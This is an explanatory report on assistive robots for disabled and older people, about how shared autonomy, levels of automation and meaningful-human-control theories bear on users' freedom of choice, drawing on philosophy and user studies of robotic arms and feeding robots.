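# Preserving human freedom of choice and meaningful control over autonomous robots

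## Robots that people depend on, and the two kinds of control at stake

An assistive robot does physical tasks, or helps with them, for people who find them difficult or impossible to do alone. Some of these robots feed people, some fetch things, and some carry people from place to place. Much of the engineering concerns whether the robot can do the job, such as picking up a full cup without spilling it. This report is about who is in charge while the robot works. A robot that acts partly on its own can let a person drink when she is thirsty without calling anyone, but it can also take decisions away from her, sometimes in ways she does not notice. That puts her freedom of choice at risk, which means having real options and being the one who decides among them.

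### The machines and the people who use them

Four kinds of machine come up often. A wheelchair-mounted arm, such as the Manus or the Jaco, is a robotic arm fixed to the frame of a powered wheelchair, with a gripper for picking things up. A feeding robot is an arm that takes food from a plate and brings it to the user's mouth. A powered wheelchair with sensors detects walls, doorways and people, and can slow down or steer to avoid hitting them. A mobile manipulator is an arm on a base that drives itself, so it can fetch something from another room.

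*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) screened 1,981 papers on these machines and reviewed the 87 that met its criteria, which included having a study with users. Most of the work is aimed at people with motor impairments, people who are blind or have low vision, and older adults. The potential need is large. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that, in the United States alone, over 17 million people have a disability that makes independent living difficult and over 9 million have difficulty with self-care. These figures count people who might benefit from some kind of help, not people who own a robot.

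The research does not closely match the help people need. Nanavati and colleagues compared the tasks people need help with to the tasks robots did in 87 papers. They found that the papers concentrate on getting around, feeding and housework (in which they included most picking up and moving of objects). Dressing, bathing and managing medicines get little attention relative to demand. None of the papers dealt with using the toilet or getting out of bed, tasks that may need special hardware. So even a person with a very good robot arm will probably still depend on human carers for some of their most private daily tasks.

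Half of the papers involved no participants with disabilities. Nearly all the early studies, in which researchers ask what a robot should do, included them, but most of the later evaluations of finished systems tested only people without disabilities. This matters for any claim about control, because a student who could pick up a cup unaided may not mind much when the robot gets it wrong.

### Why the robot has to do some of the work

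A woman with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting both arms and both legs) might have enough movement left in one hand to push a joystick. Her wheelchair has a robotic arm mounted on it. A cup, a box of tissues and a letter are on the table in front of her, and she wants the cup.

To control the gripper, she has to set seven things: its position in three dimensions, its orientation in three more, and how far it is open. The arm may have six or seven joints. Her joystick gives two signals, forward-back and left-right, and some joysticks also twist, which adds a third. People who cannot use a joystick may use a switch or head movements instead, but these rarely give more signals. According to Wang and colleagues, candidates for these arms can usually give two to three signals.

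The standard way around the shortage is mode switching. The joystick controls one small group of movements, or mode, at a time, and the user changes modes by pressing a button or in some other way. With two signals and seven things to control, she needs at least four modes. She moves the gripper forward and across until it is near the cup, then switches modes to lower it. She switches again to turn the wrist so the fingers can go around the cup, sees that she is a little too far to the left, and switches back to correct it. She switches once more to close the gripper. She still has to bring the cup to her mouth and keep it upright on the way.

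Turning the gripper is the confusing part because, under standard control, the same push on the joystick can turn it in quite different ways depending on where it is already pointing. The user therefore has to work out the gripper's pose before each correction. Defining all movements relative to the gripper does not help much either. Wang and colleagues report that in earlier tests with the Manus arm, this made tasks 18% slower and required 23% more mode switches.

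In their own experiment, eleven people without disabilities, aged 22 to 28, used a seven-joint robot arm and a three-signal joystick to move a banana from a plate to a bowl, pour cereal from a box, and open a cabinet. With standard mode switching, a trial took about 112 seconds on average, with 11 mode switches and 53 pauses in the joystick input. The participants had full use of their hands and buttons under their fingers. Someone with a tremor who could give only two signals would probably do worse, though the experiment did not test that.

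Some of the burden comes from bad interface design and can be reduced without automation. Wang and colleagues also tested a better assignment of joystick movements, in which pushing sideways turns the gripper and pushing forward moves it in the direction it is pointing. Average time fell to 77 seconds and mode switches to about seven, without the robot having to guess what the user wanted. But 77 seconds is still a long time to move a banana or open a cabinet door, and a person who relies on the arm does such things many times a day.

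The case for automation is stronger when the user's input is poorer. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2025) reviews systems that read electrical signals from the user's muscles or brain. These signals are noisy, carry little information per second, and vary between people and within the same person over time. A user who can control a robot only through such signals may be unable to steer every movement herself, and may be able to reach a cup only if the robot fills in part of the movement.

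### Teleoperation, shared autonomy and full robot autonomy

Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot acts without a person commanding it at the time. In teleoperation, at the low end of the scale, a person directly controls each movement, as the woman does when she works through her modes. In full autonomy, at the high end, the robot plans and makes every movement itself once the task has begun. Shared autonomy lies between the two and combines the person's commands with the robot's own during the task. Farhadi and colleagues describe its aim as avoiding both complete automation and leaving the person with the whole burden.

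A common way to write this down is as a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u_human is the movement the person commands, u_robot is the movement the robot's software computes, and u is the movement the arm makes. The robot's share is α (alpha), which ranges from 0, where the person has full control of the movement, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose the woman pushes the joystick to the left, asking for 10 centimetres per second, while the software computes 10 centimetres per second straight ahead, towards the cup. With α = 0.3, she is mostly steering, and the arm moves left at 7 centimetres per second while drifting towards the cup at 3.

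Alpha is useful, but it describes only who shapes the movement at a given moment, not who chose the goal. If the woman says "the cup, please" and the arm fetches it with no further input, alpha is 1 throughout, yet the choice was hers. Farhadi and colleagues treat this as the normal division of labour in a good system, where the person leads by setting objectives and making the important decisions, without having to issue a continuous stream of small commands. But if someone else has put the letter out of the arm's reach, she cannot read it even when alpha is 0 and the arm follows her joystick exactly.

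Users do not always want as much automation as they can get. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which more robot autonomy did not make users more satisfied. An account of what a person loses when someone or something else does a task for her can help explain these results, and the ethics of long-term care has had one since the 1980s.

### Deciding and carrying out

Bart Collopy's *Autonomy in Long Term Care* (1988), on the care of frail older people, argues that many conflicts over autonomy begin with a failure to draw basic distinctions. It sets out six, with case studies showing how each causes trouble in practice. The most relevant to robots is the distinction between decisional autonomy, the ability to make one's own choices, and executional autonomy, the ability to act on them. Many people have the first but lack much of the second.

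Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, applies the distinction to Mrs White, an 83-year-old widow who lives alone in a cluttered apartment after breaking her hip. A nurse suggests more hours of help and mentions assisted living, but Mrs White refuses both because she likes her privacy and intends to stay. She may not be able to carry out her plans, but her ability to make them is not, or should not be, in doubt. Maitland takes from Collopy a warning that carers read "physical frailty as cognitive frailty" and then feel entitled to overrule the person for her own safety.

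A designer could build the same mistake into a robot. The woman at the table has unsteady control of her joystick. If the designer treats her wavering signal as a sign that she is undecided, and has the software take over for that reason, the designer has confused how well she moves with how well she decides.

The independent living movement, in which disabled people work for self-determination, comes to a similar view from its members' own experience. In *What is Independent Living*, Ratzka (2003) defines independence as having "the same choices and control in our every-day lives" as people without disabilities, not as doing everything by oneself or needing nobody. By that standard, a man who tells a paid assistant what to cook and when to serve it is living independently, more so than a man who can feed himself but eats whatever an institution serves at the hour it sets.

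These words can mislead because care ethicists do not all use them this way. *Living with Uncertainty*, a study of how older people make decisions, draws on the ethicist Sandman, who uses "self-determination" for making decisions and "independence" for carrying them out. In Sandman's sense, the woman with the robot arm gains independence when she can lift the cup without a carer, but in Ratzka's sense she gains it only if she has more say over her day. A manufacturer who promises independence could mean either, and a robot could provide one without the other.

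"Autonomy" is also ambiguous. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) distinguishes a machine's autonomy, which is its capacity to work without supervision, from its user's personal autonomy, which is the ability to make decisions about their own life and have them carried out. An, citing Collopy, notes that a person can exercise autonomy by delegating a task to someone able to carry out her decision. More robot autonomy can therefore accompany either more personal autonomy or less, depending on whose decision the robot carries out.

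If a robot takes over a person's part in the movement, she may also lose her means of deciding what it does. A human assistant understands a sentence, notices a frown and can be told to stop halfway, but a robot arm may have nothing to go on except two numbers from a joystick. In that case, the woman shows that she wants the cup by steering towards it, and if she changes her mind on the way and wants a tissue, she shows that by steering too. She also needs to be able to refuse. *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* counts the freedom to decline or withdraw from an action as part of autonomy, along with the freedom to carry one out.

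A further difficulty is that most daily decisions are small. The philosopher George Agich, whose work Maitland discusses, contrasts the deliberate weighing of clear alternatives with the ordinary choices people make out of habit and temperament, with little reflection. Deciding whether to move into a care home calls for deliberate weighing, but a robot that helps someone at the table deals almost entirely with ordinary choices, such as whether to take a sip now or finish a letter first, and nobody wants to confirm those on a screen.

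### Control a person has and control a person feels

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. It usually matches the control a person has, but people can feel more or less control than they have. If the robot corrects the last few centimetres of the reach without the woman noticing, she may believe that she guided the gripper to the cup herself. She may also feel that she controls nothing if the arm obeys every push exactly but turns in ways she cannot predict.

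In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants reported feeling significantly more in control with the rearranged joystick than with standard mode switching. The robot did not choose a goal or add its own input towards one under either scheme. The schemes differed in how easily people could predict what a push of the joystick would do. The study had only eleven participants, but the result fits the idea that feeling in control depends heavily on understanding the machine.

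The feeling of control has its own value. *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings* (Andresen and Puggaard, 2008) reviews evidence that older people who feel in control of their activities are more alert and report better well-being, and that people can experience autonomy while relying on others for help. The trial plan covered residents of nine Danish nursing homes who all needed daily help with at least one basic activity, such as eating or dressing. It measured autonomy by asking residents how they saw their own situation, which is a sensible choice for a study of well-being.

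A user's feeling of control would be an incomplete test of a robot. A designer who aims only at that feeling can produce it by hiding what the robot does, leaving the user content with control she does not have. How researchers measure the sense of agency and what more a system needs for a person's control over it to be meaningful are separate questions, and the user's own report cannot settle either by itself.

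The woman at the table pushes the joystick towards the cup, but the arm begins to curve towards the tissues. One question is how much control she still has over where the arm goes, and how she would know. Another, which takes longer to emerge, is when the robot's help begins to restrict her. Suppose the arm is very good with cups and poor with paper. She drinks whenever she likes, but her carer comes less often because the robot is there, so the letter on the table stays unopened.

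## What freedom of choice and meaningful control require

Suppose the woman at the table lives in a care home and could have one of two robot arms. The locked arm follows every movement of her joystick, so alpha is 0, but only the home's manager can change its speed, reach, and working hours. The scheduled arm follows a routine she wrote. It brings her tea at eight, opens the curtains, and puts the post in front of her at ten. It takes no joystick commands while it works, so alpha is 1 throughout.

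Alpha describes only who shapes the movement, so it is not enough to determine which arm leaves her more in charge. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what else matters, some about control and responsibility and others about freedom.

### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans, rather than computers, to control decisions to use lethal force and remain responsible for them. The phrase gained wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to develop a theory of it that would also cover civilian robots.

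Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human presence is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little of it. They base a better standard on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, who hold a person responsible for an action when the process behind it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street but be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour does not respond to the reason he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply a similar standard to the whole process.

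Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. By "respond", a sense they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they mean that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Good results therefore do not prove tracking. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. Similarly, if an arm's software has learned to head for the red object, and the woman's cup is red, the arm will seem to work well for months, until somebody gives her a blue cup.

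The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for it. In a care home, the condition is not met if the engineers know that the arm cannot tell hot tea from cold but assume the staff will check, while the staff accept that the tea is their job but believe the arm measures the temperature. Nobody is then in a position to prevent a scald, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

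Neither condition requires anyone to be steering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control without being nearby or acting at the time, so the scheduled arm is not ruled out. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished two kinds of reasons. Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as wanting to brake now, and distal reasons are the plans and values behind it, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond to every reason of one kind and to none of the other. The locked arm responds well to proximal reasons, because it goes left when she pushes left. It can serve her plan to answer a letter before lunch only if the manager has allowed it enough reach. The scheduled arm carries out her plans but does not respond to the headache she has this morning.

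The headache matters because of Nozick's test. A routine she wrote in January may still match what she wants in June, but if she cannot change or interrupt it, the match is luck, because she would get tea even if she no longer wanted it.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep such advance instructions up to date. They write about software agents, not robots. In their example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence. She writes down the purposes it should pursue, the limits on what it may do, what it should consider in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. The arm's instructions might be to serve tea at eight, never open the drawer of private papers, put its user's sleep ahead of punctuality, and stop and ask if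 the cup is not on its shelf.

The inspection matters because decisions that are each reasonable can add up to a result the user doesn't want. In the example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, whom the research leader is committed to supporting. Similarly, an arm that puts off opening the post whenever the tea runs late could leave a letter unopened all week. The proposal also assumes that the user can write her own instructions. A woman with two noisy signals may need a carer to type the instructions, and then the arm follows the carer's understanding of what she wants.

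### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track human reasons, but they leave open whose. A system can be under meaningful human control without always responding to its operator, provided it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of a designer, a policy-maker or someone else in the chain. They also accept that such a system may pursue bad goals.

One objection is that a robot could meet both conditions, read literally, without giving the person it serves any say. A feeding robot might serve every resident at noon and finish in fifteen minutes because that suits the staff rota. If the rota changed, the manager would change the time and the robot would follow. The manager knows what the robot can and cannot do, and accepts the blame if somebody chokes. But nobody asks the resident who would like to eat lunch slowly at one o'clock.

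A defender of the account can point out that a system must respond to the "relevant" reasons, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say vary with the setting. For instance, a service robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress in its user than a service robot in a shop should, and the moral norms between carer and patient apply to it. At a mealtime, probably no one's reasons are more relevant than those of the person eating. On this reading, the noon robot fails the tracking condition, however smoothly it follows the rota.

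People involved in elder care seem to share that view, up to a point. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked several groups, including residents, about a robot that reminds a resident of a therapy session she then refuses to attend. All the groups put her autonomy ahead of her care, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. Residents also wanted a say in which of the robot's services to use. Participants agreed less about cases where a resident could not judge a danger, and some put safety first.

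The reply works, but it brings the resident in through a judgement about what matters in a care home, which the two conditions do not supply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about the norms. A manager who sincerely believes that fixed mealtimes are best for frail people will conclude that the noon robot meets the tracking condition.

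The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further ambiguity in the idea of a reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows it. The woman reaches for her cup because she believes it holds water. If a cleaner has left bleach in it, she has a motivating reason to drink and a strong normative reason not to. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition depend on them. A person in the grip of an addiction, for example, has plenty of motives but lacks the ability to act on good reasons.

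That reading works well in the bleach case but is less convincing when she wants a glass of wine. Someone who thinks she would be better off without the wine could claim that an arm refusing to pour it is tracking her reasons, even though it is going against her wishes. One way to block this claim is to count her decision as a normative reason in itself, and to give it considerable weight when the consequences fall only on her. That seems right, but it requires the designer to add another moral view to the condition.

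Veluwenkamp's own worry is that, on some moral theories, tracking cannot show who is responsible for what a robot does. These theories, which include classical utilitarianism, hold that reasons belong to nobody in particular, so if the resident's thirst is a reason to bring her water, it is a reason for everyone. A robot that tracks the resident's reasons then equally tracks the manager's. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility to the tracing condition alone. Baum and colleagues instead argue that reasons attach to people through their roles. For example, a duty of confidentiality binds a researcher as a member of her institution.

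In a care home, the appeal to roles would help hold the manager to the duties of a carer. It would help the resident less, because in Baum and colleagues' scheme the instructions come from whoever delegates the task, and that may well be the manager. They want the instructions to be open to challenge and the people a system affects to contribute to inspections, but contributing gives a resident less control than deciding when to have lunch.

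### From two conditions to a specification

An engineer cannot directly build "responds to the relevant reasons". For *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) brought together engineers, philosophers and designers, who used brainstorming to get from the two conditions to four properties that a developer could work on. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly easily to a robot arm.

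The system needs explicit boundaries on both what it can do and what it ought to do. For example, a robotic arm may be able to take a biscuit from another resident's plate, but it should not. People and the machine need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits, so that a carer does not let go of a cup because they wrongly think the arm has gripped it. Those responsible for the system need the ability and authority to change what it does. Finally, anyone investigating an outcome should be able to trace it through the machine's actions to the human decisions behind them, and whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they will answer for it.

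The requirement about authority bears most directly on the locked arm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The woman can judge that the arm is too slow, but she has no authority over its speed, so it would be unfair to blame her steering if the soup is cold by the time it reaches her mouth. The rule also shows how the scheduled arm could go wrong. Final authority over the routine is little use to her if she cannot tell what the arm has been doing, just as a driver who may take the wheel at any moment is poorly prepared to do so after losing track of the road.

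A good record would show her that the manager shortened the arm's reach, and when, so she would know whom to ask, but the manager still wouldn't have to listen.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes different principles, which give more attention to regulators, remote supervisors and manufacturers, and to how training and software updates change a system after its release. Calvert reports that nobody has yet developed an explicit framework for healthcare, and gives as the reason that a support system there always has a clear human controller. That may be true of the surgical robots and decision-support software that Calvert reviews, but it is much less clear for the locked arm, where the resident has the joystick, the manager controls the settings, and the manufacturer may be able to send an update overnight.

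### Interference, real options and unchecked power

Both conditions are meant to keep someone answerable for the machine, so they leave questions about the user's freedom largely open. Political philosophers disagree about what freedom is, and the two arms illustrate their differences.

Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) described negative liberty as the absence of interference by other people. Being unable to do something does not make a person unfree in this sense unless someone else is preventing it. So neither the woman's paralysis nor a robot that lets her reach things again changes her negative liberty. On this view, there is also nothing wrong with the locked arm as long as the manager leaves the settings alone. If the manager shortens its reach so that she can no longer get at the biscuits, that looks like interference. But if the manufacturer had sold the arm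 with the shorter reach, nobody would have interfered with her, even though she would be just as unable to reach the biscuits.

Amartya Sen's capability approach measures freedom by what a person is really able to do and be, given her body, equipment and surroundings. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat. By this measure, either arm could add a good deal to her freedom, and the scheduled arm perhaps more, since it leaves her time and strength for other things.

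However, the number of options is a poor guide to freedom of choice. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man alone in a pit who can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. He can make choices all day but still lacks an adequate range of options. The woman would be in a milder version of his position if a robot arm could reach four kinds of biscuit but no letters.

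Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. He calls this domination. The usual illustration is a slave whose kindly master leaves him in peace most of the time, but who is still a slave. The manager of the locked arm may be kindly too, and may have kept the settings generous for years. But the woman knows that one complaint too many could lose her the use of the top shelf, so she keeps quiet about the soup. Looking for acts of interference would not reveal this domination, and neither would listing the things she can reach.

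In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen discusses a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. She might have no help, helpers provided by social services or volunteers, or well-paid servants who have to obey her. In terms of capability, her freedom is much the same with the helpers as with the servants, because she can go out with either. In Pettit's view, she is free only with the servants, because the other help depends on somebody's continuing goodwill. Sen thinks both comparisons are informative, and he is unwilling to give up the distinction between having helpers and being stuck indoors.

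He has a point. Anyone who uses a robot depends on people who could stop it working, including the electricity company, and the word "domination" would lose its use if it covered all of them. Pettit objects to power that nobody checks. The manager need not hand over every setting, and some, such as the maximum force near a person's face, may require an expert. The woman's position would already change if the manager had to tell her before altering anything, give a reason, and defend it to someone outside the home if she objected. The user of the scheduled arm needs similar protection from its manufacturer. If an update rewrote her routine, alpha would still be 1 and the tea might still arrive every morning, but someone else would be deciding when.

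### Depending on others without handing over one's life

None of these accounts implies that she would be better off needing nobody. Philosophers of relational autonomy such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar argue that people develop and keep the ability to run their own lives through their relationships with others. Formosa describes this ability as including reflecting on one's values, imagining oneself otherwise, and trusting oneself to do what one sets out to do. A carer can help her keep that trust by asking a question and waiting for the answer, or weaken it by finishing every sentence for her. On this view, she can depend on others and still be autonomous, but her autonomy depends greatly on how they treat her.

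Relationships can also harm a person in ways she would not report, because people adjust what they want to what they can have. After two years with an arm that cannot reach the bookshelf, the woman may sincerely say that she has no interest in books. Formosa explains that theories on which a person is autonomous if she endorses her own desires have difficulty with such cases. The alternative is to require that she act on the right values, but then somebody has to justify which values are right. The capability approach avoids part of this difficulty because it takes into account that the shelf is out of reach, whatever she now says about books.

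Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) associated some robots with greater independence and mobility, but worried that relying on robots too much would create a new dependency and leave people more isolated. People who receive care might weigh these benefits and risks differently.

Formosa's main argument is that users do not always lose autonomy when a robot takes over a decision. Sally, for example, cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that can make the tea lets her set a goal she could not set before. If she had to steer it by remote control, she would have more control over the robot but less over her afternoon, because she would spend it steering instead of reading. If the robot can find its own way around obstacles such as a cat, both its autonomy and Sally's personal autonomy increase.

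This is the best case for the scheduled arm, but Formosa argues that a person loses some autonomy when she hands over an important decision, even if she agreed to do so and the robot decides well. His examples include a robot that chooses which phone calls to put through and one that picks a child's school. How the robot asks for agreement also matters. Formosa distinguishes robots that wait for an instruction from robots that act unless the user objects, and imagines one that calls the emergency services after a fall unless she stops it within ten seconds. Someone who needs most of that time to find the right mode on her joystick would have almost no chance to object. Formosa's argument rests largely on imagined cases, many of them involving sociable robots more advanced than a feeding arm, so it shows what could happen more than what usually does.

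It also makes important and unimportant decisions look easier to tell apart than they are. Sam, a businessman in another of Formosa's examples, is glad that his robot chooses his shirt and tie because he would rather spend the time reading documents for a meeting. He has plenty of other decisions to make that day, but for someone in a care home, what to wear and when to have tea may be most of the decisions on offer. If a routine fixes all of them, that person has little left to decide.

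*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) treats identity as part of autonomy, alongside independence, choice and control, which helps explain why a person might insist on picking out her own cardigan however long it takes. The paper also describes the design of a robot guide for blind people, in which designers with visual impairments took part. The designers rejected a robot that would approach anyone it classified as needing guidance, because they preferred to decide for themselves if and when they wanted it. Users may also differ in which tasks they want to keep, so although Sally is happy to leave the cat to the robot, another user might prefer to do the steering and leave the kettle to it.

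## Deciding which parts of a task the robot does

The designer usually decides before the robot moves which steps it takes on its own and which it leaves to the user. A user can do the steering herself and leave the kettle to the robot only if the designer has made it possible to assign the two jobs separately. Otherwise, she has to hand over both or neither.

Researchers have been drawing up scales for dividing work between people and machines since the 1970s. The early scales were meant for professional operators, so they need some care when applied to everyday tasks such as helping someone with lunch.

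### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), they ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Later papers usually quote a shortened version. Applied to which piece of food a robot should bring next to the woman at the table, it goes roughly like this:

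1. The robot offers no help, and she decides and does everything.
2. It shows her all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if she approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to object, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and then tells her.
8. It goes ahead and tells her only if she asks.
9. It goes ahead and tells her only if it decides to.
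10. It decides and acts without regard to her.

For someone with slow or noisy input, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5 the robot waits for her response, while at level 6 it acts unless she stops it in time. Formosa's robot that calls the emergency services after a fall is at level 6, but in practice it is at level 7 for a user who is too slow to stop it.

The levels also don't all differ in the same way. Between levels 2 and 4, the number of options she is offered changes. Between 7 and 9, the robot does the same thing and only what it tells her changes. Each level also describes a single decision, but a lunch involves dozens. She learns little from hearing that a feeding robot is "level 5" if it asks before choosing a strawberry but not before putting a fork in her mouth.

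### Splitting the job by function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can be highly automated for one function and barely automated for another. When a robot arm serves fruit, gathering information means pointing a camera at the plate, and analysing it means working out which pieces are strawberries and where the fork could go in. Deciding means choosing a strawberry rather than a piece of melon, and acting means moving the fork.

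They advised designers to pick a level of automation for each function and then check how it would affect the human operator, who might have less work but also lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much or get out of practice. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision would be. These are sensible checks for air traffic control, one of their main examples. But they are mostly about how well the human and the machine perform together, which is not what matters when the woman chooses a strawberry. Software might learn to pick the fruit she enjoys most more reliably than she does, but she would still have lost the choice.

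Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted the approach to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They defined ten levels of autonomy according to whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. At a middle level called decision support, for example, both work out possible plans, the human picks one, and the robot carries it out. Before choosing a level, the designer should ask what the task is, how bad a failure would be, which parts the robot should do, and how well it can do them.

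Nanavati and colleagues applied this framework to assistive robots and found that a person's impairment only partly determines the division. A robot that guides a blind person has to do the sensing, but it may choose the route and lead the way, let the person pick the direction at each junction, or only suggest a direction while the person does all the pushing and steering. Someone who can see her plate but not lift a fork needs help with acting, but she may still want to decide which bite comes next and when. One drinking robot lets its user control how far the glass tilts. Yet most of the papers they reviewed tested a single level of autonomy and did not justify it.

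Some more recent work still uses a single scale. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models, sorts them from teleoperation through semi-autonomy to full autonomy. The middle category includes both people who correct a robot as it moves and people who edit what its software has written. Under teleoperation, the review mentions experimenters who approve the robot's sentences before it speaks them, which puts the experimenter firmly in control, rather than the person the robot is talking to.

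For hospitals, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the software can recommend; how far the work can continue without human input; and who has authority, meaning who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and is responsible for the outcome. Authority would be the most informative of the four for the care-home arm whose settings only the manager can change, but the older scales don't include it.

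### Human involvement and robot involvement

Most of these schemes assume that the human loses whatever control the robot gains. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, traced this assumption to how researchers use the word "autonomy". Of the 500 papers they reviewed, 235 defined autonomy or implied a definition, and in 178 of those it meant the absence of a human operator while the robot is running. Under that definition, more autonomy necessarily means less human involvement. Some models even assume that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot.

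Kim and colleagues separate six forms of autonomy:

- *Operational autonomy* is how little a human operator does while the robot runs.
- *Intentional autonomy* is how far the robot pursues a goal that its software represents, as opposed to wandering about.
- *Shared autonomy* is how far human and robot are both purposefully involved, either at the same moment or by taking turns.
- *Non-deterministic autonomy* is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified beforehand.
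- *Cognitive autonomy* is how much perceiving, reasoning and deciding the robot does.
- *Physical autonomy* is how much physical action it can take, which depends on things like whether it is confined and how long it can go without recharging.

Operational and intentional autonomy are separate axes in this scheme. A swarm of drones can do a great deal while still keeping its operator busy, and a robot that wanders at random involves neither a human nor a goal. Giving the robot a larger part in a task therefore need not reduce the person's part. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and gives robots that users program themselves as a promising example.

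The taxonomy distinguishes the scheduled arm from a hypothetical one that works out for itself when the woman would probably like tea. The scheduled arm has complete operational autonomy but low non-deterministic autonomy, because she wrote its routine herself. A scale that counts only commands given during the task would put both arms at the top, even though the second arm replaces her decision with its own.

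A person can be involved in a task without controlling it, and the "human operator" in these definitions could be anyone, including a staff member in another room. Kim and colleagues show that robot autonomy and human control can increase together, but a designer who wants both still has to check who makes each decision.

### One meal, four decisions

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, did this for a meal. Their robot was a Jaco arm holding a fork, with a camera on its wrist and a sensor that measured the force on the fork. The user chose a piece of fruit by voice or on a screen. Three decisions remained: whether the fork went into the fruit vertically or at a tilt, whether it came to the mouth level or at a tilt, and whether it started toward the mouth when the user gave the command or when the camera detected an open mouth.

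Bhattacharjee and colleagues built five modes by giving different decisions to the robot:

| Mode | Which food | How to pick it up | When to approach | How to bring it to the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | User | User | User | User |
| Automatic pick-up | User | Robot | User | User |
| Automatic timing | User | User | Robot | User |
| Automatic transfer | User | User | User | Robot |
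| Full autonomy | User | Robot | Robot | Robot |

Alpha is 1 in all five modes, even the one called low autonomy, because the robot plans and makes every movement. The modes differ only in who makes the decisions.

Some decisions matter more to the user than others, so counting how many the robot makes is not enough. In a feeding robot, automatic pick-up and automatic timing each hand over one decision. Few people care at what angle the fork enters a strawberry, as long as it picks the strawberry up. When the fork starts moving towards the user's face matters more, because she may still be chewing or may be answering a friend. People also open their mouths to talk, so an open mouth does not always mean she is ready for a bite.

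In every mode, the robot controlled the movement. One participant had a similar arm without automation. He estimated that getting a piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes, while trials with the feeding robot took a minute and a half on average. For most people in his position, steering the arm manually through a whole meal is impractical.

### What disabled users preferred

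The best-known early comparison is by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues, in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012). People with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks under either manual or automatic control. Automatic control took less effort, but mean satisfaction was higher with manual control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the tests as free of errors, so unreliable automation does not seem to be the reason. *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) offers a possible explanation for such results, that a robot working alone may leave people's need for autonomy and competence unmet. The arm is now well over a decade old, and the averages do not show which mode any one user would prefer.

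Bhattacharjee and colleagues invited ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, to their laboratory. In one part of the study, the robot ran fully automatically once the participant had named a food. Participants preferred voice control when they ate alone and the screen when they ate with a carer. One said that talking to the robot got in the way of talking to a person, but another found the screen more distracting.

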